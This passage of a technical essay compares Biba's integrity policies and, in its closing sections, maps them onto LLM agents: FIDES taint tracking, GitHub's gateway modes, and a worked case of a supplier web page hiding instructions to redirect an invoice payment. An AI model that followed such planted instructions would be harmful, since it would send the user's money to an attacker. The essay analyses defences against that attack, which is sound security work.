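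Other parts of Fraser's account support Biba. An earlier version of LOMAC had three levels, and users had to run separate text editors for files at different levels. Fraser left that feature out of the later version. LOMAC also treated every file in the shared temporary directory as low, so it demoted any program that saved its working data there and read it back. This made it impossible to run the emacs editor or the gcc compiler at the high level.

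Some programs have to read low-integrity data and write high-integrity data. The system logger collects messages from untrusted processes and adds them to a protected log, and the program that configures a computer's network connection takes settings from a remote server and writes them to protected files. The low-water-mark policy lets such programs read their input but then demotes them, so they can't write the result at the high level. Fraser exempted both programs from demotion in LOMAC, and acknowledged that LOMAC would not contain an attacker who took over an exempt program running at the high level. The labeller in Boebert and Kain's printing pipeline needed the same kind of exemption under strict integrity.

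A demoted subject can still read objects at high integrity levels, and a new subject can start at a high level. Lecture slides from the University of Illinois therefore go too far when they warn that soon no subject will be able to access those objects. The warning is fair for long-running subjects that read from many sources and need to modify trusted objects.

### A low-water mark for objects

Biba considered a variant in which objects fall as well as subjects. It has two rules:

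- If s observes o, then il′(s) = min(il(s), il(o)).
- If s modifies o, then il′(o) = min(il(s), il(o)).

The monitor now lets a subject modify an object above its own level, but lowers the object's label to match the subject's. When the maintenance program reads the contractor's CONFIDENTIAL file and updates a TOP SECRET routing routine, both the program and the routine become CONFIDENTIAL. When the logistics program then runs the routine and updates the transport database, the logistics program and the database become CONFIDENTIAL too.

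Nobody locks themselves out under these rules, but the contractor's data reaches the database. Biba objected that the variant makes improper modification apparent but does not prevent it. Because levels never rise, he also expected careless subjects to eventually pull every subject and object down to the lowest level of any object that anyone had accessed. He concluded that the variant "seems ill-suited to a computer system environment".

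The Purdue University lecture slides *Integrity* point out that an object's level changes its meaning under such a policy. In Biba's main policies, the transport database's level reflects how much harm its sabotage would do, which a bad update doesn't change. A level that falls with each contamination measures the quality of the data instead. However, the slides describe a different rule from Biba's. Their rule keeps strict integrity's ban on reading down and relaxes only the rule for writing, so only objects' levels fall.

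The spread that Biba had predicted was also a problem for a later Linux design. Shan (2016), in *Suspicious-Taint-Based Access Control for Protecting OS from Network Attacks*, marked any process that used an insecure network connection as suspicious and passed the mark on to whatever it affected. He found that if every file and directory operation passed the mark on, the number of marked processes and files could become very large, and an intruder could use this to overload the system. Shan therefore let the mark spread between processes and through executable files, but not through ordinary data files, and barred marked processes from writing to important files. This limits how many processes and files are marked, but a marked process can still put false data in an ordinary file, and an unmarked process can then read it and copy it into an important one.

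### The audit policy

Biba's other variant enforces nothing. It gives every subject and object a second label, the *current corruption level*, written cl, which changes by the same pair of rules:

- If s observes o, then cl′(s) = min(cl(s), cl(o)).
- If s modifies o, then cl′(o) = min(cl(s), cl(o)).

These labels record what has happened but don't affect what the monitor allows. Suppose each corruption level starts equal to the corresponding integrity level, and the contractor's data again passes through the routing routine to the transport database. The database keeps its integrity level of TOP SECRET, which still records its importance, but its corruption level falls to CONFIDENTIAL. An administrator who compares the two can see that something no more trusted than CONFIDENTIAL may have influenced the database. The course notes *Integrity Protection Models* compare this to tainting in software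 security, where anything derived from labeled data inherits its labels.

Biba criticized this variant less harshly than the one for objects, and presented it as a measure of possible corruption. An object's corruption level is the lowest integrity level of any information that could have gone into changing it, whether or not a program used that information. Biba noted that an analyst could refine the figure by tracing which data the program had actually used, though the change to the database would already have been made by then.

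## What does the ring policy trust a subject to do?

The ring policy lets a subject read anything and keep its level, so the system depends on the subject to keep bad data out of what it writes. Strict integrity instead bars a trusted subject from reading untrusted data, and the low-water-mark policy demotes a subject that does so.

### Strict integrity without the read rule

In the ring policy, the levels of subjects and objects never change. Biba's MITRE report defines it by two axioms:

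- A3.4: if s modifies o, then il(o) ≤ il(s).
- A3.5: if s₁ invokes s₂, then il(s₂) ≤ il(s₁).

These are strict integrity's A3.7 and A3.8 under new numbers. The ring policy drops only A3.6, the rule on observing. A TOP SECRET logistics program can therefore read the contractor's CONFIDENTIAL file and still update the TOP SECRET transport database. Because running a program counts as observing it, the logistics program may also run the contractor's code. A CONFIDENTIAL program still cannot change the database, so protection against direct sabotage is as strong as under strict integrity.

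Most of Biba's complaints about the low-water-mark policy don't apply to the ring policy. What a program reads doesn't affect which objects it can modify, so a file that it has opened for writing stays writable. A helper can read a CONFIDENTIAL file and return control to its TOP SECRET caller. The contractor's report of a collapsed bridge can go into the transport database.

Boebert and Kain's labeller no longer needs an exemption either, since it may read unlabelled data at the lower level and write labelled data at the higher one. But the output module also runs at the higher level, so it can now read unlabelled data and send it straight to the printer. A3.6 prevented this under strict integrity, but under the ring policy engineers have to examine the output module as well as the labeller.

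The same is true of every subject above the lowest level. Each one can read low and write high, which strict integrity allows only for exempt subjects, and designers no longer have a list of exemptions from which to identify the programs they must verify.

### The rings in the Multics hardware

Biba named the policy after a similar mechanism in the Multics processor, which *A Hardware Architecture for Implementing Protection Rings* (Schroeder and Saltzer, 1972) describes in detail. Each process has eight rings, numbered from 0, the most privileged, to 7. Whatever a program may read or write when running in one ring, it may also read or write when running in any lower-numbered ring. The most basic parts of the operating system run in ring 0, the rest of the supervisor in ring 1 and ordinary user programs in ring 4. A user who borrows an untrusted program can run it in ring 5, where it has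 fewer privileges than the user's own programs.

The MITRE report has a separate model of these hardware rings. Each subject s runs in ring r(s), and a smaller number means more privilege. Each object o has a highest ring from which subjects may observe it, uor(o), and a highest ring from which they may modify it, umr(o). Each subject s also has a range of rings, lir(s) to uir(s), from which less privileged subjects may call it.

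- A3.18: if s₁ invokes s₂, then either r(s₁) ≤ r(s₂), or r(s₂) < r(s₁) and lir(s₂) ≤ r(s₁) ≤ uir(s₂).
- A3.19: if s observes o, then r(s) ≤ uor(o).
- A3.20: if s modifies o, then r(s) ≤ umr(o).

If a segment has uor = 4 and umr = 1, programs in rings 0 and 1 can read and change it, those in rings 2 to 4 can only read it, and those in rings 5 to 7 can do neither. This scheme differs from the ring policy.

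| | Ring policy | Multics hardware rings |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | kernel | processor |
| Subjects | whole processes | procedures within a process |
| Levels | partially ordered | eight rings in a single order |
| Reading | no limit | limited by ring |
| Calling a more privileged subject | forbidden | allowed from a set range of rings |
| Changing the access rules | impossible while the subject or object exists | possible for privileged subjects |

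The hardware restricts reading in the opposite direction from strict integrity. A3.19 keeps less privileged programs away from the supervisor's data, but it does not stop the supervisor from reading theirs. Biba's ring policy, which is named after the hardware, likewise allows a subject to read data of lower integrity.

User programs have to call the supervisor to do useful work, but A3.5 would forbid these calls. The hardware allows them only at fixed entry points called *gates*, so that a caller cannot jump into the middle of a privileged procedure.

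Biba classed the hardware rings as a discretionary mechanism because privileged subjects can change the limits, and he warned that it could be hard to establish who was able to do what. He was more hopeful about the innermost rings, where the programs are few and seldom change. Schroeder and Saltzer also described a software safeguard that prevents a program in ring n from setting any limit below n.

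Unlike the ring policy, the processor also protects against misleading input. A malicious user program in ring 4 could call the supervisor in ring 1 to store a result at an address in a segment that only the supervisor may change. To prevent this, the processor keeps a ring number with each address and raises it to the highest-numbered ring from which a program could have influenced that address. It then checks the access as if it came from that ring, and refuses the write.

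This is in effect a low-water mark for a single address, and the supervisor keeps its full privileges for everything else. The processor does this only for addresses, so if the caller passes a valid address with a false distance stored there, the supervisor has to detect the error itself.

### What the subject has to check

Biba acknowledged that the ring policy gives weaker assurances than his other policies, particularly against indirect modification. No outside control stops a subject from reading corrupting data, so the subject "must provide internal controls to validate observed data". Some form of program verification must show that those controls work. The subject must also validate the code it uses. Biba's example is a program that checks at run time that it has the proper library routine.

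The Purdue University slides distinguish three things that people might mean when they trust a subject at a given level:

- It can produce information of that level from any data.
- It can produce information of that level from data at that level or above.
- It can produce information at any level up to its own, provided that the data it reads is at least as trusted as what it produces.

The ring policy needs the first kind of trust, which is the most demanding because it places no condition on the input. In *Biba's Other Policies*, Young likewise describes it as assuming that a subject can properly filter the information it receives.

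The kernel in Biba's design has to meet this standard because it takes arguments from user programs that may be hostile. It must check that the caller may access the objects holding the arguments, and that the kernel's correctness proof allows for the arguments' values. A caller that can change an argument after the check could defeat it, so Biba had the kernel copy the arguments into its own protected storage on entry and check the copies once.

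### A parser that deserves the trust

A *parser* is the part of a program that reads raw input and works out its structure. Programmers often write parsers by hand and make mistakes. In 2019, for instance, Linux developers added a missing bounds check to a file that had been in the kernel for at least 20 years and handles the headers of TCP, a basic internet protocol.

*Hardening Attack Surfaces with Formally Proven Binary Format Parsers* (Swamy, Ramananandro and colleagues, 2022) presents a parser generator called EverParse3D. A developer writes a precise description of the format, which might require one number to be no larger than the next, or a length field to fit within the message. EverParse3D then generates a parser in C and a machine-checked proof that the parser accepts only input matching the description and never reads or writes outside the memory it should use.

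The proof also rules out *double fetches*, in which a program reads the same data twice and an attacker changes it in between. Biba's kernel avoids this danger by copying its arguments, and the generated parser avoids it by reading each piece of data at most once.

Microsoft uses these parsers in Hyper-V, which runs several virtual machines on one computer. The host must read network messages from virtual machines that an attacker may control, so it is a trusted subject with untrusted input. Swamy and colleagues specified nearly 100 message types from four protocols and replaced the handwritten parsers for them. According to slides on the IETF's website, verified code now checks every network packet that passes through Hyper-V. The tool generated about 30,000 lines of C from 6,000 lines of specification, and verification took 82 seconds.

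A logistics program could treat the contractor's file the same way. It might accept only records with an existing route number, a distance within a set range and a status of open or closed. The contractor could then no longer use a malformed record to crash the program or inject code.

But the contractor could still report that an intact bridge had collapsed. The record would be well formed, so the parser would correctly accept it and the false report would enter the TOP SECRET database. To catch it, the program would need another check, such as a second report from an independent source. The proof also assumes that the developer described the right format, and it doesn't cover what the rest of the program does with an accepted record.

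The method also works only if someone can define the input format exactly. *Secure Parsing and Serializing with Separation Logic* (2025) notes that industrial uses of proven parsers have focused mainly on simple, flat packet formats, and introduces a library for richer formats, including some recursive ones. Prose on a web page has no exactly defined format, so only experiments can show how far a language model can do a proven parser's job there.

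### Why the information-flow theorem fails

Under Biba's other two policies, an information transfer path cannot end at a higher level than it started from. A counterexample shows that this is false for the ring policy:

1. Let the contractor's file o₁ be CONFIDENTIAL, and let the logistics program s₁ and the transport database o₂ both be TOP SECRET.
2. s₁ observes o₁, which no axiom forbids, and stays at TOP SECRET. It then modifies o₂, which A3.4 allows because il(o₂) ≤ il(s₁).
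3. These two accesses form an information transfer path from o₁ to o₂, yet il(o₂) is higher than il(o₁).

The program reads before it writes, so the assumption about order that Biba needed for the low-water-mark theorem doesn't rule out this path.

Some lecture slides nevertheless claim that the theorem carries over. The slides for UC Davis' *Foundations of Computer and Information Security* (2026) include the sentence "Same information flow result holds" under the ring policy. The same sentence appears in the University of Illinois' *Integrity Policies* (2009), which is based on slides that Matt Bishop provided for his textbook *Computer Security: Art and Science*. Both sets define a transfer path exactly as Biba did, so the counterexample applies to both.

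The mistake in the UC Davis slides is in the proof, which relies on each subject's level being the minimum of the levels of the objects before it on the path. Demotion makes that true under the low-water-mark policy. Without demotion, s₁ is still TOP SECRET after reading a CONFIDENTIAL file. The theorem fails even though the slides state it only for paths with more than one subject, because a second TOP SECRET program could read the database and update a TOP SECRET route plan. That would lengthen the path without lowering the level of its last object.

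Both sets of slides also include the claim that the ring policy "eliminates indirect modification problem". This may be a loose way of making a true point. The low-water-mark policy prevents indirect modification by lowering subjects' levels, which the preceding slide presents as a drawback. The ring policy avoids the lowering, but only by permitting indirect modification.

Biba's definition of a path considers only accesses, not what the program does with the data, so a path exists even if the logistics program validates the file properly. A defender of the slides could argue that proper validation stops corrupt information from flowing, but the axioms don't guarantee that the program's validation works.

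A3.4 implies that il(oₙ₊₁) ≤ il(sₙ), so the last object on a path is never more trusted than the last subject. This limits which subjects could have made the final change, but not where the information came from. Biba stated no information-flow theorem for the ring policy.

### The secrecy policy without its write rule

Biba compared the loss of A3.6 to removing the *\*-property* ("star property"), Bell and LaPadula's write rule, from a secrecy policy. Without that rule, a spy still cannot open a secret file but can get a copy through a Trojan horse. Similarly, under the ring policy, a saboteur cannot change the transport database directly but can feed false data to a program that can.

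In both cases, the kernel stops only the direct attack, and programs outside the kernel have to stop the indirect one. Biba argued that nobody could assure how those programs would behave, and concluded that the ring policy could not protect effectively against indirect threats.

This is harsher than his earlier statement that program verification must show that a subject's checks work. The two are consistent if the later passage is about ordinary user programs, which nobody has verified. A verified parser gives some assurance, but only about the program that uses it. The ring policy gives the same freedom to every unverified program at the same level.

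## How do the three policies treat the same sequence of accesses, and which did Biba recommend?

Suppose a program reads trusted data, reads untrusted data, writes to an untrusted object and then writes to a trusted one. Strict integrity refuses the second access, the low-water-mark policy refuses the fourth, and the ring policy allows all four. Biba recommended strict integrity, and offered the ring policy to anyone who found strict integrity too cumbersome. He thought the low-water-mark policy undesirable in practice, even though he had proved the same theorem for it as for strict integrity.

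### One program, four accesses

Suppose the TOP SECRET logistics program reads the transport database and then the contractor's CONFIDENTIAL file, which contains a report of a collapsed bridge. It then updates a CONFIDENTIAL road bulletin and, finally, updates the database. If the monitor refuses an access, the program continues with the next one.

| Step | Access | Strict integrity | Low-water-mark | Ring |
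|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | observe transport database (TS) | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| 2 | observe contractor's file (C) | refused | allowed, program drops to C | allowed |
| 3 | modify road bulletin (C) | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| 4 | modify transport database (TS) | allowed | refused | allowed |

Under strict integrity, the program makes both updates without having read the contractor's file, so the bridge appears in neither the bulletin nor the database. Under the low-water-mark policy, the bridge can appear in the bulletin but not in the database. Under the ring policy, it can appear in both.

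If the contractor invented the collapse, strict integrity keeps the false report out of both the bulletin and the database. The low-water-mark policy confines it to the bulletin, which was never more trusted than the contractor's file. The ring policy lets it into the database unless the program catches it. None of the policies can admit a true report and keep out a false one, because the monitor checks labels, not content.

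The next table sets out the rules behind these results. Under the low-water-mark policy, il(s) means the subject's current level.

| | Strict integrity | Low-water-mark | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| s may observe o | if il(s) ≤ il(o) | always, but s drops to min(il(s), il(o)) | always |
| s may modify o | if il(o) ≤ il(s) | if il(o) ≤ il(s) | if il(o) ≤ il(s) |
| s₁ may invoke s₂ | if il(s₂) ≤ il(s₁) | if il(s₂) ≤ il(s₁) | if il(s₂) ≤ il(s₁) |
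| Levels | fixed | subjects' levels can fall | fixed |
| Information-flow theorem | T3.2 | T3.1, if each subject observes before it modifies | none |
| Recovery | not needed, since a refused read changes nothing | restart the subject | the subject loses no rights, but someone has to find and repair any bad data |
| Assumption about the subject | produces good data from data at its own level or above | adds no bad data of its own, but bad sources can contaminate it | produces good data from any input |

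FreeBSD's *mac_lomac* describes how a program can avoid the restart by starting at a lower level than it is entitled to and keeping the ability to raise its level again. If the program reads untrusted data before raising its level, the proof of T3.1 no longer covers it, because that proof holds only if levels never rise. Such a program needs the same trust as a subject under the ring policy.

### How much each policy trusts the program

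The last row of the table follows the Purdue University lecture on Biba, which treats the policies as based on different assumptions about subjects. Strict integrity and the low-water-mark policy have similar assumptions. Under either policy, a TOP SECRET program that has read only TOP SECRET data may write to TOP SECRET objects, so both require trusting the program to handle that data properly. The low-water-mark policy also requires trusting a program demoted to SECRET to turn SECRET data into something fit for SECRET objects. Under strict integrity, a TOP SECRET program never reads SECRET data.

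Young describes strict integrity as placing very little trust in subjects. That is fair as a comparison, but the policy still requires considerable trust, since a program can corrupt the database just by miscalculating. Purdue University's lecture *Integrity Protection* (2010) concludes that integrity requires trust in every subject able to write critical data, and that a small security kernel is therefore no longer possible. A small kernel can still enforce Biba's axioms, but it can't ensure that what the trusted programs write is correct. The lecture adds, however, that designers don't need to worry about *covert channels*, which are hidden signals, such as variations in timing, that a program can use to leak secrets.

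### Which policy allows more?

A *run* is a sequence of accesses, and a policy allows a run if it allows every access in it. In this comparison, each subject and object starts at the same level under all three policies, and no other controls, such as secrecy rules, apply.

The low-water-mark policy then allows every run that strict integrity allows:

1. If strict integrity allows s to observe o, then il(s) ≤ il(o).
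2. In that case min(il(s), il(o)) = il(s), so under the low-water-mark policy the observation does not lower the subject's level.
3. The same is true of every observation in the run, so all subjects keep their starting levels throughout.
4. The two policies have the same rules for modifying and invoking, and here they apply them to the same levels. Every modification and call that strict integrity allows therefore succeeds under the low-water-mark policy too.

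The reverse is false, because the first three steps of the example form a run that the low-water-mark policy allows and strict integrity does not. In this sense the low-water-mark policy is "strictly more usable", as Secure Systems Lab puts it.

But the result applies only to runs in which no access fails. In the four-step example, strict integrity refuses the program the contractor's file, but the program carries on and can still update the database. The low-water-mark policy lets it read the file and then refuses the update. A program that can work without the file is therefore better off under strict integrity.

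The comparison also depends on the starting levels. If the program had started at CONFIDENTIAL, strict integrity would have allowed the first three steps too, since the program could then read both sources and write the bulletin. For a single program, a suitable fixed level exists whenever every object it modifies is at or below every object it observes. The low-water-mark policy is less demanding, because a modified object has to be at or below only the program's starting level and the objects the program observed earlier. It therefore allows some runs that no fixed level does, such as updating the database and then reading the contractor's file. It also spares people from choosing the right level in advance, which Secure Systems Lab counts among the burdens of strict integrity.

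A similar argument shows that the ring policy allows every sequence of observations and modifications that the low-water-mark policy allows. The starting integrity level of subject s is il₀(s), and its level at a later time t is ilₜ(s).

1. The ring policy allows every observation, so only modifications could fail.
2. If the low-water-mark policy allows s to modify o at time t, then il(o) ≤ ilₜ(s).
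3. Levels never rise under that policy, so ilₜ(s) ≤ il₀(s).
4. Joining these, il(o) ≤ il₀(s). Under the ring policy s is still at il₀(s), so it may modify o.

Again the reverse is false, since the ring policy allows all four steps of the example and the low-water-mark policy refuses the last.

### Why calls break the pattern

The argument fails once subjects can call each other. Let s₁ be a SECRET scheduling program and s₂ the TOP SECRET logistics program, and consider this run:

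1. s₂ observes the contractor's CONFIDENTIAL file.
2. s₁ invokes s₂.

Under the low-water-mark policy, s₂ falls to CONFIDENTIAL at the first step. The call then succeeds, because a SECRET subject may invoke a CONFIDENTIAL one. Under the ring policy, s₂ is still TOP SECRET, so the monitor refuses the call. Under strict integrity, the monitor refuses both steps.

Biba remarked in a footnote to the MITRE report that a demotion can only shrink the set of objects a subject may modify and the set of subjects it may invoke. This is correct, but a demotion can also enlarge the set of subjects that may invoke the demoted subject. Objects keep their levels under this policy, so when a subject tries to modify an object, only the subject's level can have fallen, which makes the test harder to pass. When one subject invokes another, the target's level can also have fallen, which makes the test easier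 to pass.

Compartments can produce the same effect. A budgeting program at (SECRET, {logistics, budget control}) cannot call a logistics program at (TOP SECRET, {logistics}). If the logistics program reads the cost forecast and drops to (SECRET, {logistics}), the budgeting program can call it.

These extra calls do not endanger trusted objects while s₂ is demoted, because s₂ can no longer change those objects, but they could after a restart. If s₂ returned to TOP SECRET with the call from s₁ still waiting, a SECRET program would have triggered a TOP SECRET one, which the invocation rule is meant to prevent. A restart must therefore discard any calls that arrived while the subject was demoted.

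The ring policy allows every sequence of accesses and calls that strict integrity allows, because it has the same rules except the one on reading. It also allows every sequence that the low-water-mark policy allows, as long as no subject calls a demoted one.

### Biba's recommendation

Biba made his recommendation for the part of the secure Multics where users' programs would run, and he relied on the hardware rings for the kernel. He described his set of policies as a preliminary selection and acknowledged that none of them addressed every integrity problem users would have.

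Biba gave two reasons for choosing strict integrity. The first was that it offered "the greatest practicable protection", because the ban on reading down is a significant barrier to Trojan horses. He granted that the low-water-mark policy protects about as well, but thought its changing levels made it undesirable.

His other reason was that strict integrity is relatively easy to understand. Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman had recently proved that no general method can determine whether an arbitrary set of access rules will ever let a subject gain a given right. Biba took such results as a warning against elaborate policies, and argued that a simple rule applied everywhere is the easiest to enforce in a certifiable way.

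Biba expected strict integrity to be most useful where many subsystems need different levels of protection and share data across those levels. If all the shared objects sit at the highest level by convention, nobody has to read down to use them, so the ban on reading down has little effect. Ordinary access control lists, which name the users who may read or change each file, might then be enough.

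For places where strict integrity proved too cumbersome, the MITRE report has a series of fallbacks:

- The ring policy gives programmers more freedom, but leaves indirect sabotage to programming conventions and users' own checks.
- If even that is too restrictive, a system can fall back on the version of the secrecy policy in which subjects write only at their own secrecy level, although that version cannot protect the transport database.
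- In a generally benign setting where enforcing any of these is impractical, administrators can use the low-water-mark audit policy, though only to find corruption after the event.

The enforced low-water-mark policy is absent from the list, although Biba had proved that it would stop untrusted data from moving to higher integrity levels. He preferred a policy that, by his own account, gives no effective protection against indirect threats. He evidently thought the stronger protection was not worth having subjects lose rights as they work.

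This is harder to accept given his conclusion to the report, where he argued that programming difficulties often disappear once users are familiar with a policy, whereas ignored protection problems turn into breaches. That argument seems to favour the low-water-mark policy as well. A defender of Biba could reply that programmers can learn a fixed rule once, but that under the low-water-mark policy they must also know everything a program and its library routines have read so far.

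Biba had no experience of using any of the policies on Multics, and said that practice would have to show how useful strict integrity was. UC Davis' *Lecture 6* (2025) describes a later system, LOCUS, that applied a related idea to software. It rated programs by trustworthiness, from 0 for untrusted upwards, and users had to accept the risk of running software with a lower rating by giving a special command, run-untrusted. The low-water-mark policy would have let the code run without such a command and demoted the process.

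### Which reasons belong to the 1970s?

Biba's complaint that demotion makes general-purpose programming awkward depends partly on how Multics was organised. A process worked on behalf of a user and contained many subsystems, and the mandatory policies applied to the whole process. Biba expected these policies to change a process's rights rarely, if ever. If one subsystem read an untrusted file, all the others in that process would be demoted too.

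Linux spreads a user's work over many short-lived processes. Under LOMAC, the low-water-mark module that Fraser wrote for Linux, an administrator's shell can run at the high level and start a separate process to read a downloaded file. LOMAC demotes that process and any children it starts afterwards, but the shell stays high and can start another process to edit a system file. Replacing a demoted process also takes little time. In Fraser's benchmarks, a 450 MHz PC running LOMAC created about 3,800 processes a second.

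Li, Mao and Chen (2007) found in *Usable Mandatory Integrity Protection for Operating Systems* that short-lived processes did not remove the need for exceptions in a similar design for Linux. Each process is either high or low, and a high process becomes low when it communicates with the network, receives data from a low process, or reads or executes a file that may be contaminated. Low processes cannot perform sensitive operations. They reported that this basic policy met their security goal but would stop many existing applications from running and make many common ways of administering a computer impossible.

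They therefore added limited exceptions. For example, the program that accepts remote logins from administrators keeps its integrity level when it receives network traffic, but still drops if it reads a low-integrity file or receives data from a low-integrity process. Members of their research group used successive prototypes for a few months and needed few exceptions. The trial was small and the users were specialists, but it suggests that Biba was right about the pure policy and too pessimistic about a version with exceptions.

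Li and colleagues also gave a reason for wanting levels that change. On Linux, the program insmod loads new code into the kernel. An administrator at the keyboard may have good reason to run it, but if the file-transfer server starts a shell that runs insmod, an attacker has almost certainly taken over the server. The program and the user account can be the same in both cases, so the monitor has to track where the request came from. A level that falls on contact with the network and passes to child processes records this in a single bit. Fixed levels could also separate the two cases, but only if someone had already labelled the server as untrusted.

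Biba's argument from simplicity rested partly on the fact that MITRE already had a method for verifying secrecy rules of the same form as strict integrity. His more general point, that people make mistakes with complicated rules, has stayed relevant longer. Li and colleagues made the same point about SELinux, a widely used Linux security system with thousands of policy rules on a typical machine. But they used it to argue for a simple policy with demotion, so simplicity does not by itself favour fixed levels.

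The protection against Trojan horses does not depend on the period either, because the theorems hold on any machine that enforces the axioms. But strict integrity would restrict a modern computer much more than a time-sharing system whose users mostly shared files with one another. LOMAC treats every network connection as low, and with that labelling, a high process under strict integrity could not read from the network at all.

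Young judged that only strict integrity had much continuing influence. That may be true of teaching, but it is less true of later engineering, since Fraser, FreeBSD, and Li and colleagues all built systems with demotion.

Two of Biba's objections to the low-water-mark policy are that a subject can lose a right in mid-task and that only a restart restores it. Both follow from the policy's axioms, so they apply to any machine. Being able to start new processes easily helps when a job divides into trusted and untrusted parts, but not when a trusted write has to depend on untrusted data, as with the contractor's report of the bridge.

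## Which policy describes an agent that becomes untrusted after reading a web page?

The low-water-mark policy describes this agent. Under its axiom A3.1, a trusted subject (the agent) becomes untrusted after reading an untrusted object (the page). An agent that reads the same page and keeps all its permissions follows the ring policy. Strict integrity describes an agent whose *planner*, the part that decides which tool to call next, never sees the page.

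### The conversation as the subject

When Biba's rules are applied to an agent, the subject should be the conversation rather than the language model. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) treats a model as a function that takes a list of messages and tools and returns either a reply or a request for a tool call. What the model reads in one conversation doesn't change it, and a company may run thousands of conversations on the same model. A hostile page affects only the conversation whose context contains it.

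The other terms then map as follows:

| Biba's term | In an agent |
|---|---|
| subject | the running conversation, with everything in its context |
| low object | a web page, or an email from a stranger |
| high object | the record of a bank account |
| observe | fetch the page into the context |
| modify | make a payment, which changes the account record |
| invoke | hand part of the work to another agent |

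Without the rule on invoking, A3.3, a demoted conversation could invoke a fresh, trusted agent to make the payment. A saved conversation is an object until someone resumes it, so the software has to save its level along with its text. Otherwise, closing and reopening the conversation would make it trusted again while the page was still in its context.

With H for trusted and L for untrusted, A3.1 gives the conversation's level after it reads the page:

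il′(s) = min(il(s), il(o)) = min(H, L) = L

From then on, A3.2 stops it from modifying anything at H, including the account.

The simplest kind of agent keeps the same permissions after reading a web page, as a subject does under the ring policy. Biba expected such a subject to validate what it reads, and here the validation consists of the model's ability to ignore planted instructions.

Under strict integrity, a conversation that can make payments stays at H, and A3.6 keeps the page out of its context. The full version of Microsoft's planner comes close to this by storing untrusted results in variables that the planner can pass on without reading.

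### The basic planner in FIDES

Costa and colleagues build their planner, FIDES (Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System), from a basic planner that is a low-water-mark agent. The basic planner uses *taint tracking*, which attaches labels to data and passes them on to everything derived from that data.

Two components share the work. The planner receives the latest message and chooses one of three actions, which are to query the model, call a tool or finish with an answer. The planning loop carries out the action and returns the result to the planner. Each label has an integrity part, either T (trusted) or U (untrusted), and a separate confidentiality part. The integrity part works like this:

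1. When a message m arrives, the planner adds it to the history h and updates the history's label: ℓ(h′) = ℓ(h) ⊔ ℓ(m).
2. If m came from the user or a tool, the planner asks the loop to query the model with the whole history. The loop gives the model's response the same label as the history.
3. If the response requests a tool call, the planner passes the request to the loop. The call and each of its arguments take the response's label.
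4. The loop checks the call against the security policy and aborts the run if the call fails the check.
5. Otherwise the loop runs the tool. It labels the result by joining the labels of the call, its arguments and all the data the tool may have read. Anything the tool may have written gets the same label.

The symbol ⊔ is the *join*, or least upper bound. FIDES puts trusted data at the bottom of its lattice, so T ⊔ U = U, the same result as taking the minimum in Biba's model.

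The policy for step 4 applies to *consequential actions*, tool calls with effects serious enough that only a trusted context should be able to trigger them. Costa and colleagues allow such a call only if the join of its own label and all its arguments' labels is T. The basic planner copies those labels from the history, so a consequential call succeeds only if every message in the history was trusted when the model proposed the call.

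The planner updates the label in step 1, before the model sees the new message. The model therefore never reads the page while the conversation is still labelled trusted, which satisfies Biba's assumption that a read and the resulting demotion are indivisible.

Step 5 also lowers the levels of objects, which Biba's main low-water-mark policy leaves unchanged. If an untrusted conversation saves a note, the note becomes untrusted, as it would under the variant that Biba rejected. That variant left important objects open to bad data, but in FIDES the action rule protects them, provided that someone has listed as consequential the tools that can change them. Unlike in Biba's policies, the note can become trusted again if a trusted conversation overwrites it without reading it. This is safe because none of the old text survives.

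### A supplier's page and an invoice

Suppose a user asks an agent to look up a supplier's delivery times on its website, save a note about them and pay the supplier's £480 invoice. The user's message gives the amount and the account number, so the agent doesn't need the page to make the payment. Of these three actions, only the payment is consequential.

| Step | Event | Label of the message | Conversation afterwards |
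|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the user makes the request | T | T |
| 2 | the model asks to fetch the page, and the loop allows it | T | T |
| 3 | the page arrives | U | U |
| 4 | the model asks to save a note, and the loop allows it | U | U |
| 5 | the tool confirms that it has saved the note | U | U |
| 6 | the model asks to pay £480, and the loop refuses and stops the run | U | U |

If the page contains hidden instructions to send the money to a different account, the payment fails at step 6 whether or not the model follows them. The note may contain the attacker's text, but it is untrusted, so any later conversation that reads it is also demoted.

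Under the ring policy, the agent would make the payment, and who received the money would depend on how well the model resisted the hidden text. Under strict integrity, the monitor would refuse the fetch, so nothing from the page would reach the agent. It could then pay the right account, but it would have no delivery times to put in the note.

The order of work matters here, as it did for Biba's programs. An agent that paid first and then fetched the page could do both. But the user's message mentions the payment last, so a model that follows the order of the request will fetch the page first and then be unable to pay.

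### A choice that some writing hides

Some recent writing merges strict integrity and low-water-mark into one rule. Narisetty and colleagues, who use Biba's model to compare agent defences, say that a subject may not read data below its level "without being lowered to that level". The ban on reading down comes from strict integrity, but allowing the read when the subject is lowered turns the rule into the low-water-mark policy. Their second rule, against writing up, belongs to both policies.

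The merged rule accurately describes a demoted agent, but it hides the choice between two policies that Biba ranked very differently. In the supplier example, strict integrity leaves the user with a paid invoice but no note, while low-water-mark leaves them with a note but an unpaid invoice. The merged rule also covers only data below the subject's level, whereas Biba's minimum covers both that data and levels that cannot be ranked against each other. This makes no difference to an agent with just two levels.

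GitHub's software keeps the two policies apart. GitHub's *gh-aw-mcpg* (2026) is a gateway that sits between agents and their tools, and its code defines three modes:

- Strict mode, the default, blocks every read or write that breaks the label rules.
- Filter mode blocks the same writes. When a tool returns a list, it removes the items that the agent may not read and passes on the rest.
- Propagate mode allows the read and adjusts the agent's labels. The agent keeps only the integrity tags that it shares with what it has read. Writes that break the rules still fail.

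The first two modes refuse, and the third demotes the agent. The demoted agent keeps only the tags it shares with the data, which is how Biba handled compartments. For secrecy, propagate mode adds the data's tags to the agent's, much as the high-water mark did in ADEPT-50.

GitHub filters what agents read when they run on its code repositories, according to its documentation. It ranks issues, comments and code changes as merged, approved, unapproved or none, mostly by who wrote them and whether the project has accepted them. Each workflow has a minimum level, and a gateway removes anything lower before it reaches the model. In public repositories the minimum is "approved" by default, so an agent normally receives comments from a project's members but not from strangers. Biba's design for shared mailboxes on Multics worked the same way.

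A workflow that looks for spam has to read everything, so its operator sets the minimum to "none". GitHub advises reviewing such a workflow's output before applying it. The operator has in effect chosen a low level for the agent in advance, as strict integrity requires, but human review has to replace the rule against writing up.

### Exposure and compromise

The labels in the supplier example would be the same if the page were honest, because the agent is demoted when untrusted text enters its context (*exposure*), whether or not that text makes it do something wrong (*compromise*).

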